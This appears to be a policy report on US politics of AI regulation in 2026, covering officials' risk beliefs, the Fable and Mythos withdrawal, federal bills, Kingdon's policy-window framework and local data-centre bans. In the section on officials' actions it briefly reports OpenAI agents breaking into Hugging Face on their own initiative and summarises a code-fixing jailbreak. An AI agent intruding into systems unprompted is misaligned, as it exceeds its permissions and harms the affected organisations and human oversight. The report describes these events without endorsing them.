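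Trump said that strong regulation would bankrupt the leading companies, while Sacks said that it would protect them. Rules could do either, though not both, depending on how officials wrote them, so the risk of regulatory capture is a reason to write them carefully. California's safety law, for example, puts its main duties on large developers.

Sacks's advice that companies slow down on their own also leaves out a legal problem. One company can slow down without permission, but rivals that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, which is why Amodei raised the exemption. Liability deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the economist Steven Shavell, analyses this limit. A company that risks causing more damage than it could pay for has too little reason to be careful, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no courts to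 hear a claim.

A warning can be true even if the person giving it is self-interested. Sacks and Huang, who played down the risk, also had interests, since Sacks is a venture capitalist and Huang sells chips to companies in the AI race. Jacob Coxon had given up his job at Anthropic when he issued his warning.

### Present harms first

Some officials believe in the danger but consider it less pressing than AI's present harms. Before the 2026 warnings, Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that he was concerned about a "Terminator nightmare", but that most Americans did not realise AI was already sorting their job applications and choosing their advertisements. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes an April meeting of a House subcommittee that turned towards existential fears. Several of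 the worries it lists were more immediate, such as federal workers typing sensitive data into chatbots and AI tools that make pornographic images of real people.

The practical case for addressing present harms first is that they already have victims and legislators can check whether a remedy works. Legislative time is also scarce, and work on a hypothetical AI takeover leaves less of it for discrimination in hiring.

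In public opinion, at least, concerns about existential risk and present harms do not seem to compete. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it without making them less worried about present harms. Some remedies also address both, since a regulator with the staff to test a hiring system could learn to test a frontier model. But a pause would do almost nothing about the AI systems that employers already use, so an official who puts present harms first has a consistent reason to prefer safety rules.

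### What officials tell researchers

Officials' public statements are an unreliable guide to what they believe, and researchers have rarely surveyed them about AI. The best recent evidence comes from *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 111 American security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July. Of these, 87 per cent worked or had worked for the federal government.

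Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. One in four put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 at 10 per cent or more, so most considered one unlikely. Yet among those who gave both an estimate of the risk and the highest level they would accept, 61 per cent put the risk at or above that level, so many of them found even a small chance too large. When asked for the three greatest AI threats to national security, 72 per cent included misuse by adversaries and 39 per cent included people gradually handing over decisions to AI.

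These practitioners were much more worried than Trump has sounded in public, but they may not be typical of officials. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited them through professional networks, which probably over-represented people who already thought AI important, and 93 per cent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, supported the survey. The published figures also do not separate current officials from former ones.

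Evidence about elected politicians is weaker still. *What Washington Says About AGI*, an online analysis, used one AI model to search for public statements on AI by every member of Congress and another to score them. It found about 20 members who took artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) seriously. About a third of those worried mainly about losing a race to China. For 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, it found no substantial statement on AI. The scores are noisy, the analysis seems to predate the July breach, and members may hold views they haven't stated publicly. But silence on this scale suggests that many legislators had no firm view on AI.

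Other surveys mostly asked about different things. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57 per cent of the aides surveyed favoured combining federal and state AI rules, but this concerns who should regulate AI and reveals little about how dangerous aides think it is. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI. It notes that there have been few studies of political elites, and cites research in which American voters rated society-wide AI risks as more likely and more serious than AI experts did.

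No published survey seems to have asked serving legislators and the public the same question about catastrophic risk, so the size of the gap between their beliefs is unknown. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 65 per cent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but there is no matching figure for Congress.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Officials' actions can reveal more than their statements. On 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To comply, it switched off both models for all customers. The two share an underlying model, but Fable was meant for the public, while Mythos lacked some of Fable's safeguards.

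The government's letter did not explain the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get a model past its safeguards. The technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular set of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration had found only minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. The company supported a power to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with a transparent process.

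On 26 June officials let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June they lifted the controls. The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Officials were more broadly concerned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models.

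The government withdrew a leading American company's best products only ten days after Trump issued an executive order stating that it created no compulsory licensing. This was a striking step for an administration that opposed AI regulation, cared about growth and wanted to stay ahead of China. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the change to April, when Anthropic announced how good Mythos was at hacking. Officials can evidently act within weeks when they believe in a danger.

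Officials took seriously the danger of people using AI for cyberattacks. In June they halted an Anthropic model over a jailbreak that, according to the company, had led to no harm. A month later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on their own initiative, which is much closer to a loss of control, but the White House monitored the situation without ordering OpenAI to stop anything. The difference may be partly legal, because export controls suit a threat from foreign users better than a failed test. But the June order had extended to Anthropic's own staff, so officials could probably have found a way to restrict OpenAI if they had been as alarmed.

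A grudge may also have played a part in the withdrawal. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that the withdrawal may have been legitimate but argues that this history gives little reason to trust the administration's motives. A grudge probably wasn't the only reason, since officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners in late June and did not clear a broad launch until July. Fear of cyberattacks probably drove both decisions, though the quarrel may have made officials harsher on Anthropic.

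Officials' disbelief also left them badly prepared to judge a model when they did get worried. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that dismissiveness about the risks had meant "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts", and that approvals had become "almost vibes-based", according to the business news site PYMNTS.

### Choosing which experts to believe

Experts disagree so widely that an official can find a respected one to support almost any view. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who puts it at effectively zero. In its survey, the experts who knew least about AI safety research were the least worried. Learning about the research may make people more worried,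 or worried people may be more likely to study it.

Officials without technical staff cannot easily settle such disputes, so their view often depends on whom they ask for advice. Trump relied on Sacks and phoned Huang, and both played down the danger. Several of the security practitioners told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that the government lacked the expertise to check companies' claims for itself. Politico described how Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned about AI risk, had paid for staff in congressional offices, which gave sceptics a reason to distrust worried aides as well as the companies.

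The company heads were the best-informed witnesses, but their warnings were among the easiest to dismiss. They gave up little by calling for a slowdown while their companies kept training models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, because a speaker could make them whether or not they were true. A company could have made its warning more convincing by slowing down alone, but it would have lost its place in the race. OpenAI did halt one model's rollout before the White House meeting, but by then Trump had made up his mind.

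But the administration distrusted the companies only selectively. It discounted their heads' warnings as self-interested, then accepted their promises to police themselves, which served their interests at least as well.

### Officials who took the warnings seriously

Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan and an ally of Trump, said Amodei's essay had convinced him "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. He may have had votes in mind, since Michigan is a swing state, but he had little to gain from contradicting Trump on an issue few voters ranked high. His change of mind shows that a company head's warning could persuade a Republican the president supported.

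Republican Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI covers AI's "existential risk", Basu reports, and *What Washington Says About AGI* lists him among the members of Congress who take that danger seriously. John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a narrow plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Republicans are therefore not united in doubting these risks, and doubt alone cannot explain why Congress has passed nothing.

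Believing in catastrophic risk does not necessarily lead officials to support a pause. Hawley favors liability, Thune's plan would let training continue, and President Biden's order on frontier models did not limit training. Doubt explains the White House's refusal better than it explains other officials' caution. Trump's view matters more than Rogers's or Hawley's because he can veto whatever Congress passes, and his term runs until January 2029.

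## Problems, proposals and politics: why no policy window has opened

President Trump's disbelief would matter less if two-thirds of both chambers of Congress wanted the same AI bill, because they could override his veto. In mid-September 2026, members had dozens of AI bills before them, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The next day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that none seemed to have a critical mass of support. John Kingdon's account of policy change, the multiple-streams framework, helps show what was missing.

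### How a window opens

Kingdon set out the framework in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). To find out why officials take up some ideas and ignore others, he conducted 247 interviews about health and transport policy with people in and around the federal government. He concluded that three processes, which he called streams, run largely independently of one another.

In the problem stream, statistics, complaints about existing programmes and focusing events can lead officials to see a condition as a problem the government should act on. In the policy stream, specialists such as congressional staff, academics and lobbyists circulate proposals, often for years, and revise or drop some of them. Proposals tend to survive if they look technically workable, fit the specialists' values and seem likely to win over politicians and the public. The politics stream consists of the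 national mood as officials perceive it, the balance of organised interests, and changes in who holds office, such as a new president or a new majority in Congress.

Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who spend time, money and reputation promoting a solution. They look for a problem to attach it to and a politician who will back it. Supporters of urban mass transit, for example, promoted it as a cure for congestion, then for pollution, then for energy shortages. Kingdon called this joining of the streams "coupling" and thought it worked only while a policy window was open.

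A policy window opens when a problem becomes pressing or the politics change. Some openings are predictable, such as the start of a new Congress. Windows close when officials feel they have dealt with the problem, when they try to agree and fail, when the event that alarmed them fades from attention, or when the people who cared leave office. A window also closes if nobody has a proposal ready.

### From explanation to prediction

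The framework is much easier to apply after the event than before it. An analyst can say the streams came together whenever a law passes, and can nearly always find a stream that was not ready when one fails. Critics such as Paul Sabatier objected that the framework made few claims that evidence could disprove.

In *Straightening the Three Streams* (2015), Nicole Herweg, Christian Huß and Reimut Zohlnhöfer tried to repair this by splitting the process in two. An agenda window gets officials to seriously consider a proposal, and a later decision window gets it adopted. They and other scholars then wrote hypotheses for each stage. They proposed that a problem is more likely to open a window if it threatens officials' re-election, and that adoption is more likely if the proposal's sponsor holds a leadership post, no opponent can block it, and voters care about the problem. Sponsors can also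 build a majority by making concessions or packaging measures together.

An analyst could have checked these conditions in early September 2026, before the outcome was known. Few voters ranked AI high among their concerns, and the president, who could block any bill, opposed regulation. One condition looked better, because John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was sponsoring the narrow plan on catastrophic risks. The hypotheses therefore implied that Congress would discuss AI and pass nothing, with testing rules getting further than a pause. That is roughly what happened, but it is weak support for the hypotheses, because Congress was already unlikely to pass a major law weeks before an election.

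### One technology, several problems

By mid-September, few members of Congress denied that AI posed a problem, but they disagreed about what it was. Senator Bernie Sanders worried about systems acting outside human control. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, asked for a classified briefing on the testing of frontier models, Chinese access to advanced chips and AI-enabled cyberattacks on infrastructure, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Other members cared more about jobs or electricity bills. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that, in the last week of September, the only AI measure that could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one on electricity costs.

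How officials define a problem affects which remedy seems sensible. Those who fear hacking favor security tests, while those who fear extinction favor a halt. A legislator worried about power bills has no particular reason to support either. The definition also affects which committee takes charge, and eNCA notes that responsibility for AI is scattered across committees that rarely act together.

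The bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, covers nearly every definition of the problem. Its list of "adverse AI incidents" includes loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. Such a broad definition may attract more supporters, but they could later disagree about what the law is for.

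The sponsors also disagreed about which department should be in charge. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan chose the Commerce Department, which Trahan said would keep the work in public view and outside "the national security apparatus". Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would give new powers to the Department of Homeland Security, and Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted a new department. These disagreements are partly about control, because a congressional committee usually gains influence when a department it oversees gains power.

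### What each federal plan would do

The table compares the main plans before Congress in September. It draws on *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office, the text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), and reports by Roll Call, eNCA and Common Dreams.

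| Plan | Systems covered | Main requirement | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Superintelligence, and "advanced" AI | Permanent ban on the first, pause on the second | Total, until a new agency has set rules |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Published safety plans, audits and incident reports | Emergency orders lasting 45 or 90 days |
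| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Government testing | Only if the developer refuses to take part |
| "Kill switch" bill (Lieu, Moran) | The most powerful models | Ability to throttle, suspend or shut down a model | Government shutdown orders |
| Senate plan (Thune, Amy Klobuchar) | No published text | Tests and reports on catastrophic risks | Unclear |
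| Stop Rogue AI Act (Josh Gottheimer, Mike Lawler) | AI agents that organisations use | Voluntary federal guidelines | None |

The Sanders-Casar bill is the only one of the six that contains an AI pause, and the only one without a Republican sponsor. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed it and that it was unlikely to pass. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what Sanders's office calls the "corporate death penalty".

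The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is weaker than it first looks. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request, and those that refused could not release their models and would be fined at least $1 million a day. But the bill attaches no consequence to failing a test, so a company that took part could still release a model that performed alarmingly. The tests would mainly inform Congress, to which the Energy Department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight. The department's options for dealing with superintelligence would include nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

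The FRONTIER Act is a disclosure law with emergency powers. Companies with revenues above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to publish safety plans and undergo yearly audits. Those with revenues above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion would also need a licensed outside verifier with constant access to their records. If a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", the commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. The secretary would have to make a new finding every 90 days to keep the order in force, and the company could challenge it in court.

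Such an order could halt training, so the FRONTIER Act comes closer to a pause than its title suggests. But it could stop only a particular developer's model, on evidence of a present danger, and officials would have to keep justifying it. Under the kind of AI pause voters have been asked about, companies would instead have to show that their systems were safe. The act would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. It could therefore leave a worried president with less freedom than the administration had in June, when it used export controls against Anthropic.

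Hashim and colleagues count the SAFE AI Act as the only one of the strongest bills with a Republican sponsor, but Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). That made the FRONTIER Act the most fully developed House plan with support from both parties.

### Whether a pause could be written into law

A pause needs a threshold, an end condition and a way to check compliance. The Sanders-Casar summary leaves the threshold vague because it does not say which systems count as "advanced". It defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and a prosecutor could plausibly argue that the best models already on sale fit that description. An AI company could not tell from the summary which of its projects would become illegal.

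The threshold in the FRONTIER and Hawley-Blumenthal bills is much clearer, at 10^26 operations. It suits rules about testing, because it is easy to calculate and a company that crosses it only has to do some paperwork, but it would be very strict as a threshold for a pause. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so 100,000 of them working at 40 per cent of their peak would pass 10^26 in about 29 days. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3 had already passed it by early 2025. A ban on training above that level would stop the leading companies from replacing the models they now sell.

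A pause could set a higher compute limit, but legislators would then have to keep lowering it as researchers learned to get more from the same compute, and companies might still make progress through many smaller runs and experiments. The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this by counting later modifications towards a model's total compute. It also lets officials raise the threshold by regulation, but its summary lists no power to lower it.

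The Sanders-Casar pause would end when a new cabinet-level agency was running and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. That endpoint is more definite than proof of safety, but the pause's length would depend on politics. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013 because Republicans wanted changes to its structure first. AI companies would want the new agency to open quickly and write lenient rules, and a president who agreed could arrange both. The pause might last three years or a few months, and Congress would have little control over its length.

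Compliance with a pause is much easier to check inside the United States than in other countries. Officials could require companies to register large training runs and show their records to inspectors, like the verifiers proposed in the FRONTIER Act. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill calls for proposals on monitoring AI hardware and cloud computing. For other countries, the Sanders-Casar summary offers only a policy of seeking international agreements and using export controls.

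These gaps could be filled. A small team of lawyers and engineers could probably draft a usable compute threshold and inspection rules within months. But in September 2026, a senator who had just decided to support a pause would not have found a bill that settled what the pause would cover.

In March, Sanders had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. It would stop construction of new data centres until Congress enacted safety legislation. This avoids some of the difficulty, because a building is much easier to define and inspect than a level of capability. The bill is also an example of what Kingdon saw in mass transit, since it attaches fear of AI to a project many voters already disliked for other reasons. But it would leave companies free to train new models in the data centres they already have.

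### The fight over state laws

Federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, has divided supporters of AI safety rules more than any question about the rules themselves. Companies want one set of requirements instead of several. Many Republicans agree, and a bill needs Republican votes. Preemption is therefore the obvious concession for a Democrat to offer, but many people who want a federal law think it gives up too much.

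Their distrust comes partly from 2025, when Republicans tried to override state laws without putting much in their place. The House passed a ten-year bar on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. By November Republicans were trying again, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). After that attempt failed too, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

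In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a more balanced trade in a draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined duties for frontier developers with a three-year override of state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written.

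The two sponsors replaced the draft seven weeks later with the FRONTIER Act. Its preemption clause bars states from imposing new duties on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. States would keep their laws on children and on how businesses use AI, along with general laws such as those on consumer protection. Their attorneys general could opt in to enforcing the federal law. The summary includes no end date, although Roll Call was still describing a three-year override in September.

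The clause targets the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Those states might lose fairly little, because the federal rules resemble theirs. California's law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, and the FRONTIER Act uses almost the same figures. Critics worry more that states could not tighten these rules if the models became more dangerous, and that a Commerce Department that disliked regulation would write the federal standards. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, adds that the bill displaces state laws although its own version might not survive review, and that it drops the June draft's whistleblower protections.

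Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, so in theory she might accept it in return for a strong one. This link between preemption and the strength of the standard helps to explain why members who agreed that companies should report dangerous incidents still could not agree on a bill.

Preemption matters less for a pause, because a state that ordered its own companies to stop training would mostly push the work elsewhere. Based on the summary's wording, a state ban on risky training might even fall outside the FRONTIER Act's three protected areas, though a court could disagree.

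### Three weeks in September

Company heads called for a slowdown at a bad time for legislation. When Congress returned on 14 September, the House had four legislative days left before members went home to campaign. Speaker Mike Johnson would not act before the recess, which lasted until after election day. Some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until safeguards had passed, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI.

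The Senate had more time and a more promising bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that they disagreed about how far it should go. On 14 September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would make companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that the senators could introduce a bill before the election.

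The stall is striking because Thune had publicly disagreed with Trump. He said of rules for frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). But his deputy, John Barrasso, saw no proposal close to a vote, and several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch. Thune could schedule a vote, but he had little reason to spend the Senate's last weeks before an election on a bill that Trump had promised to resist and the House would not take up.

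Democrats could not exploit the opening either. Most of them wanted urgent action, but they were split between Sanders's ban and narrower measures. Dario Amodei, the most prominent advocate of a slowdown, had written an essay but had no bill. Hawley and Blumenthal came closest to what Kingdon described, because they had introduced their bill in September 2025 and still had it ready when the breach occurred. They wrote to congressional leaders that such incidents had removed any doubt about the danger. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, notes that big bipartisan laws now pass most often in response to crises. But the Senate had referred their bill to the Commerce Committee almost a year earlier, and the two senators were still asking for a vote.

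Their bill illustrates how many veto points an AI bill has to pass. The chair of the Commerce Committee, then Ted Cruz, could leave it in committee. Thune could decline to schedule it, and 41 senators could block it by filibuster. The Speaker had the same power over scheduling in the House, and Trump could veto the bill if both chambers passed it. A bill must get through all these stages within one two-year Congress, or its sponsors must start again.

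### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November. Early the next morning, Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) reported that they had 53 Senate seats, including two independents. A later, incomplete count in AiSeek's *Democrats Take Both Chambers, Winning 228 House Seats and 54 Senate Seats* (2026) showed them with 54 Senate seats and 228 House seats, and leading in 34 undecided House races.

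From January, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide what reaches the floor. Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz at the Commerce Committee. Republican control of the committees and the floor were two of the obstacles that stopped AI bills in September, but the filibuster and the veto will remain.

With 54 senators, Democrats would need six Republicans to end a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 13 Republicans in the Senate and about 28 in the House, even if they won every House race in which they were leading. Democrats could abolish the filibuster by majority vote, but Trump could still veto an AI bill. He vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode him once.

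That exception was the annual defence bill, which members of both parties regard as too important to lose. Supporters of AI rules might do best to attach them to such a bill, since Trump could then reject the rules only by rejecting the whole bill. This could work for incident reporting or audits, but it is hard to imagine for a pause, because Republicans who wanted the defence bill would have good reason to take the pause out first.

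The new House majority can do some things without Trump. According to Solender, Lieu had privately suggested a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats won the House. The House can create one by a simple majority. The committee could demand documents and question company staff under oath, which would put more of the evidence about incidents like the July breach in public view. That might strengthen the problem stream before any bill moved. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, also expects closer scrutiny of data centres and their demand for power.

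By early December none of the frontier bills had become law. They will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### The stream furthest from ready

The politics stream was furthest from ready in late 2026. The FRONTIER Act had a finished text, sponsors from both parties, a clear threshold and rules similar to those California companies already followed, yet it never reached a vote. Better drafting would therefore not have been enough to pass a pause. The obstacles were a president who called the danger a hoax, a Speaker who agreed with him about legislation, and a lack of time left in the session. The election removed the last two. Basu had predicted before it that consensus on federal rules would probably be out of reach until early 2029 whoever won Congress, and the number of votes needed to override a veto supports his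 prediction.

The pause would have struggled even under a friendlier president, because its proposal stream was the next weakest. The German parliament could vote within four months of Fukushima to close every reactor by 2022, partly because it could return to a phase-out law that Merkel's government had weakened only the year before. A president who wanted an AI pause would find a two-page summary with no threshold for "advanced" AI. People who want a pause can do little about Trump, but they can write a better bill while they wait, and Kingdon's work suggests that most of the useful work gets done during such waits.

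### A window that opened for testing

A rival reading is that a window did open in April 2026, when Anthropic announced how good its Mythos model was at hacking, and that officials used it for testing and reporting rules. Bullock describes a remarkable shift in what Trump officials said and did after the announcement. The results came within a few weeks of one another. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill, the White House issued its order on AI security, and Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules in the same week as the draft.

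On this account, proposals for testing won because specialists had spent years preparing them. California and New York had already enacted versions, companies had adapted to them, and officials worried about hacking understood what tests were for. Supporters of a pause had no comparable proposal. By September the government had set up a voluntary review of new models, and the September accord added audits. Officials could feel that they had dealt with the problem, which Kingdon thought was one way a policy window closes.

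The timing fits the events of the spring very well, but those of the autumn less well. Everett and Gold reported that the Senate talks had stalled on the morning of 29 September, before the companies signed anything, so the accord did not kill the bill. The prospect of the White House meeting, which Johnson had announced two weeks earlier, may have reduced the pressure on senators, but their disagreements were visible by then.

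The federal measures were also voluntary, a modest use of a window, and only the states passed binding rules. The rival reading is therefore right that an agenda window opened for testing, but the decision window in Congress stayed shut. Neither window opened for a pause, although more members of Congress were discussing a pause in September than ever before.

The testing measures could open another window. Kingdon argued that officials come to see a problem partly through feedback on existing programmes, and the accord will start producing that feedback. The signatories' first deadlines fall at the end of December and on 31 January. If a company misses them, or an auditor reports that its controls do not work, members who want a binding law will be able to cite a failed voluntary scheme, which they could not do in September.

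## Data centres: where public opposition has changed policy

While Congress failed to agree on an AI bill in 2026, hundreds of American towns, cities and counties stopped companies from building data centres. They did so despite facing much the same industry, money and arguments as in the dispute over frontier models. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that technology companies warned of lost jobs and of ceding ground to China. President Trump also attacked communities that turned projects away, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026).

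### New York's halt

On 4 June 2026 New York's legislature passed a bill to stop certain permits for large data centres for a year. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) gives the votes as 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the bill, but on 14 July she issued an executive order instead, the first statewide halt in the country.

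The order is narrower than a one-year halt on AI data centres. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), it freezes only discretionary permits from the state's environmental department, for centres able to use 50 megawatts or more, roughly the demand of 50,000 homes. It covers large data centres whether or not they run AI, and exempts those used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or specified research. Projects can go ahead if the department had declared their applications complete before 14 July, or if they need only local permits. The halt lasts until state officials finish studying the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul estimates that this will take a year, but the order sets no deadline.

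The legislature's bill would apply to data centres of 20 megawatts or more and create separate electricity and water rates for large ones. On 2 December, Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that the bill had not yet reached Hochul. As with the state's AI safety law, Hochul preferred a weaker version than the one legislators had passed, but her version could still stop a company. She was running for re-election amid anger over utility bills, and New York had not attracted the biggest data centres, so she had fairly little to lose from a halt.

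Other states were more cautious. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a similar halt because it would have blocked a project in a town that was struggling after its mill closed. By July, legislators in at least a dozen states had proposed halts, but the proposals had made little progress. Texas later paused permits for large data centres, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*. In August, however, *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) still found governors and state legislators hesitant.

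### Counties, ballots and candidates

Local governments moved much faster. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, counted temporary and permanent bans since 2023, the vast majority of them enacted by local governments in 2026. By 7 October nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had a halt or ban, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). The two totals may use different definitions, so comparing them does not give a reliable growth rate.

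Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, found at least 50 local ballot measures on data centres across 13 states in 2026 (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). By 4 November, voters had decided 47 of them and chosen tighter control in 46. On 9 November, the council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5 to 0 to extend its halt on data centre applications, for both rezoning and building permits, until 30 June 2027.

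Candidates have responded to public opposition to data centres. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the Democrat Josh Shapiro and the Republican Stacy Garrity, who were running for governor of Pennsylvania, had each run advertisements attacking the other's past support for data centres. Candidates of both parties for lower offices also campaigned against data centres. A July poll found that 56 per cent of the state's voters approved of Shapiro, but only 24 per cent approved of how he was handling data centres. The next month he announced what he called the "strictest guardrails in the nation".

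Companies have cancelled some projects, though the totals being quoted are unreliable. In February, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that the research firm Sightline was tracking nine cancellations. That spring, a claim spread widely that half of the American capacity due in 2026 faced delay or cancellation. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) disputes this and traces the claim to an article about shortages of electrical parts. Even if the claim were true, it would be weak evidence of public opposition.

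### Where the 72 per cent comes from

The most quoted poll result is that 72 per cent of Americans oppose an AI data centre in their community, while 21 per cent support one. EconoTimes attributes it to a Quinnipiac University survey of 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September. Quinnipiac found 65 per cent opposed in March, so opposition rose 7 points in six months. This result is easy to confuse with two others that share the 72 per cent figure. In the March poll, 72 per cent of opponents gave electricity costs as a reason, and in New Jersey 72 per cent of residents oppose a data centre in their own town.

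Other pollsters also found majorities opposed. Gallup found that seven in ten adults were opposed and 48 per cent were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). The Annenberg survey found 61 per cent opposed, up 12 points since February and March. The lowest recent figure is 57 per cent, in Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, published on 23 November.

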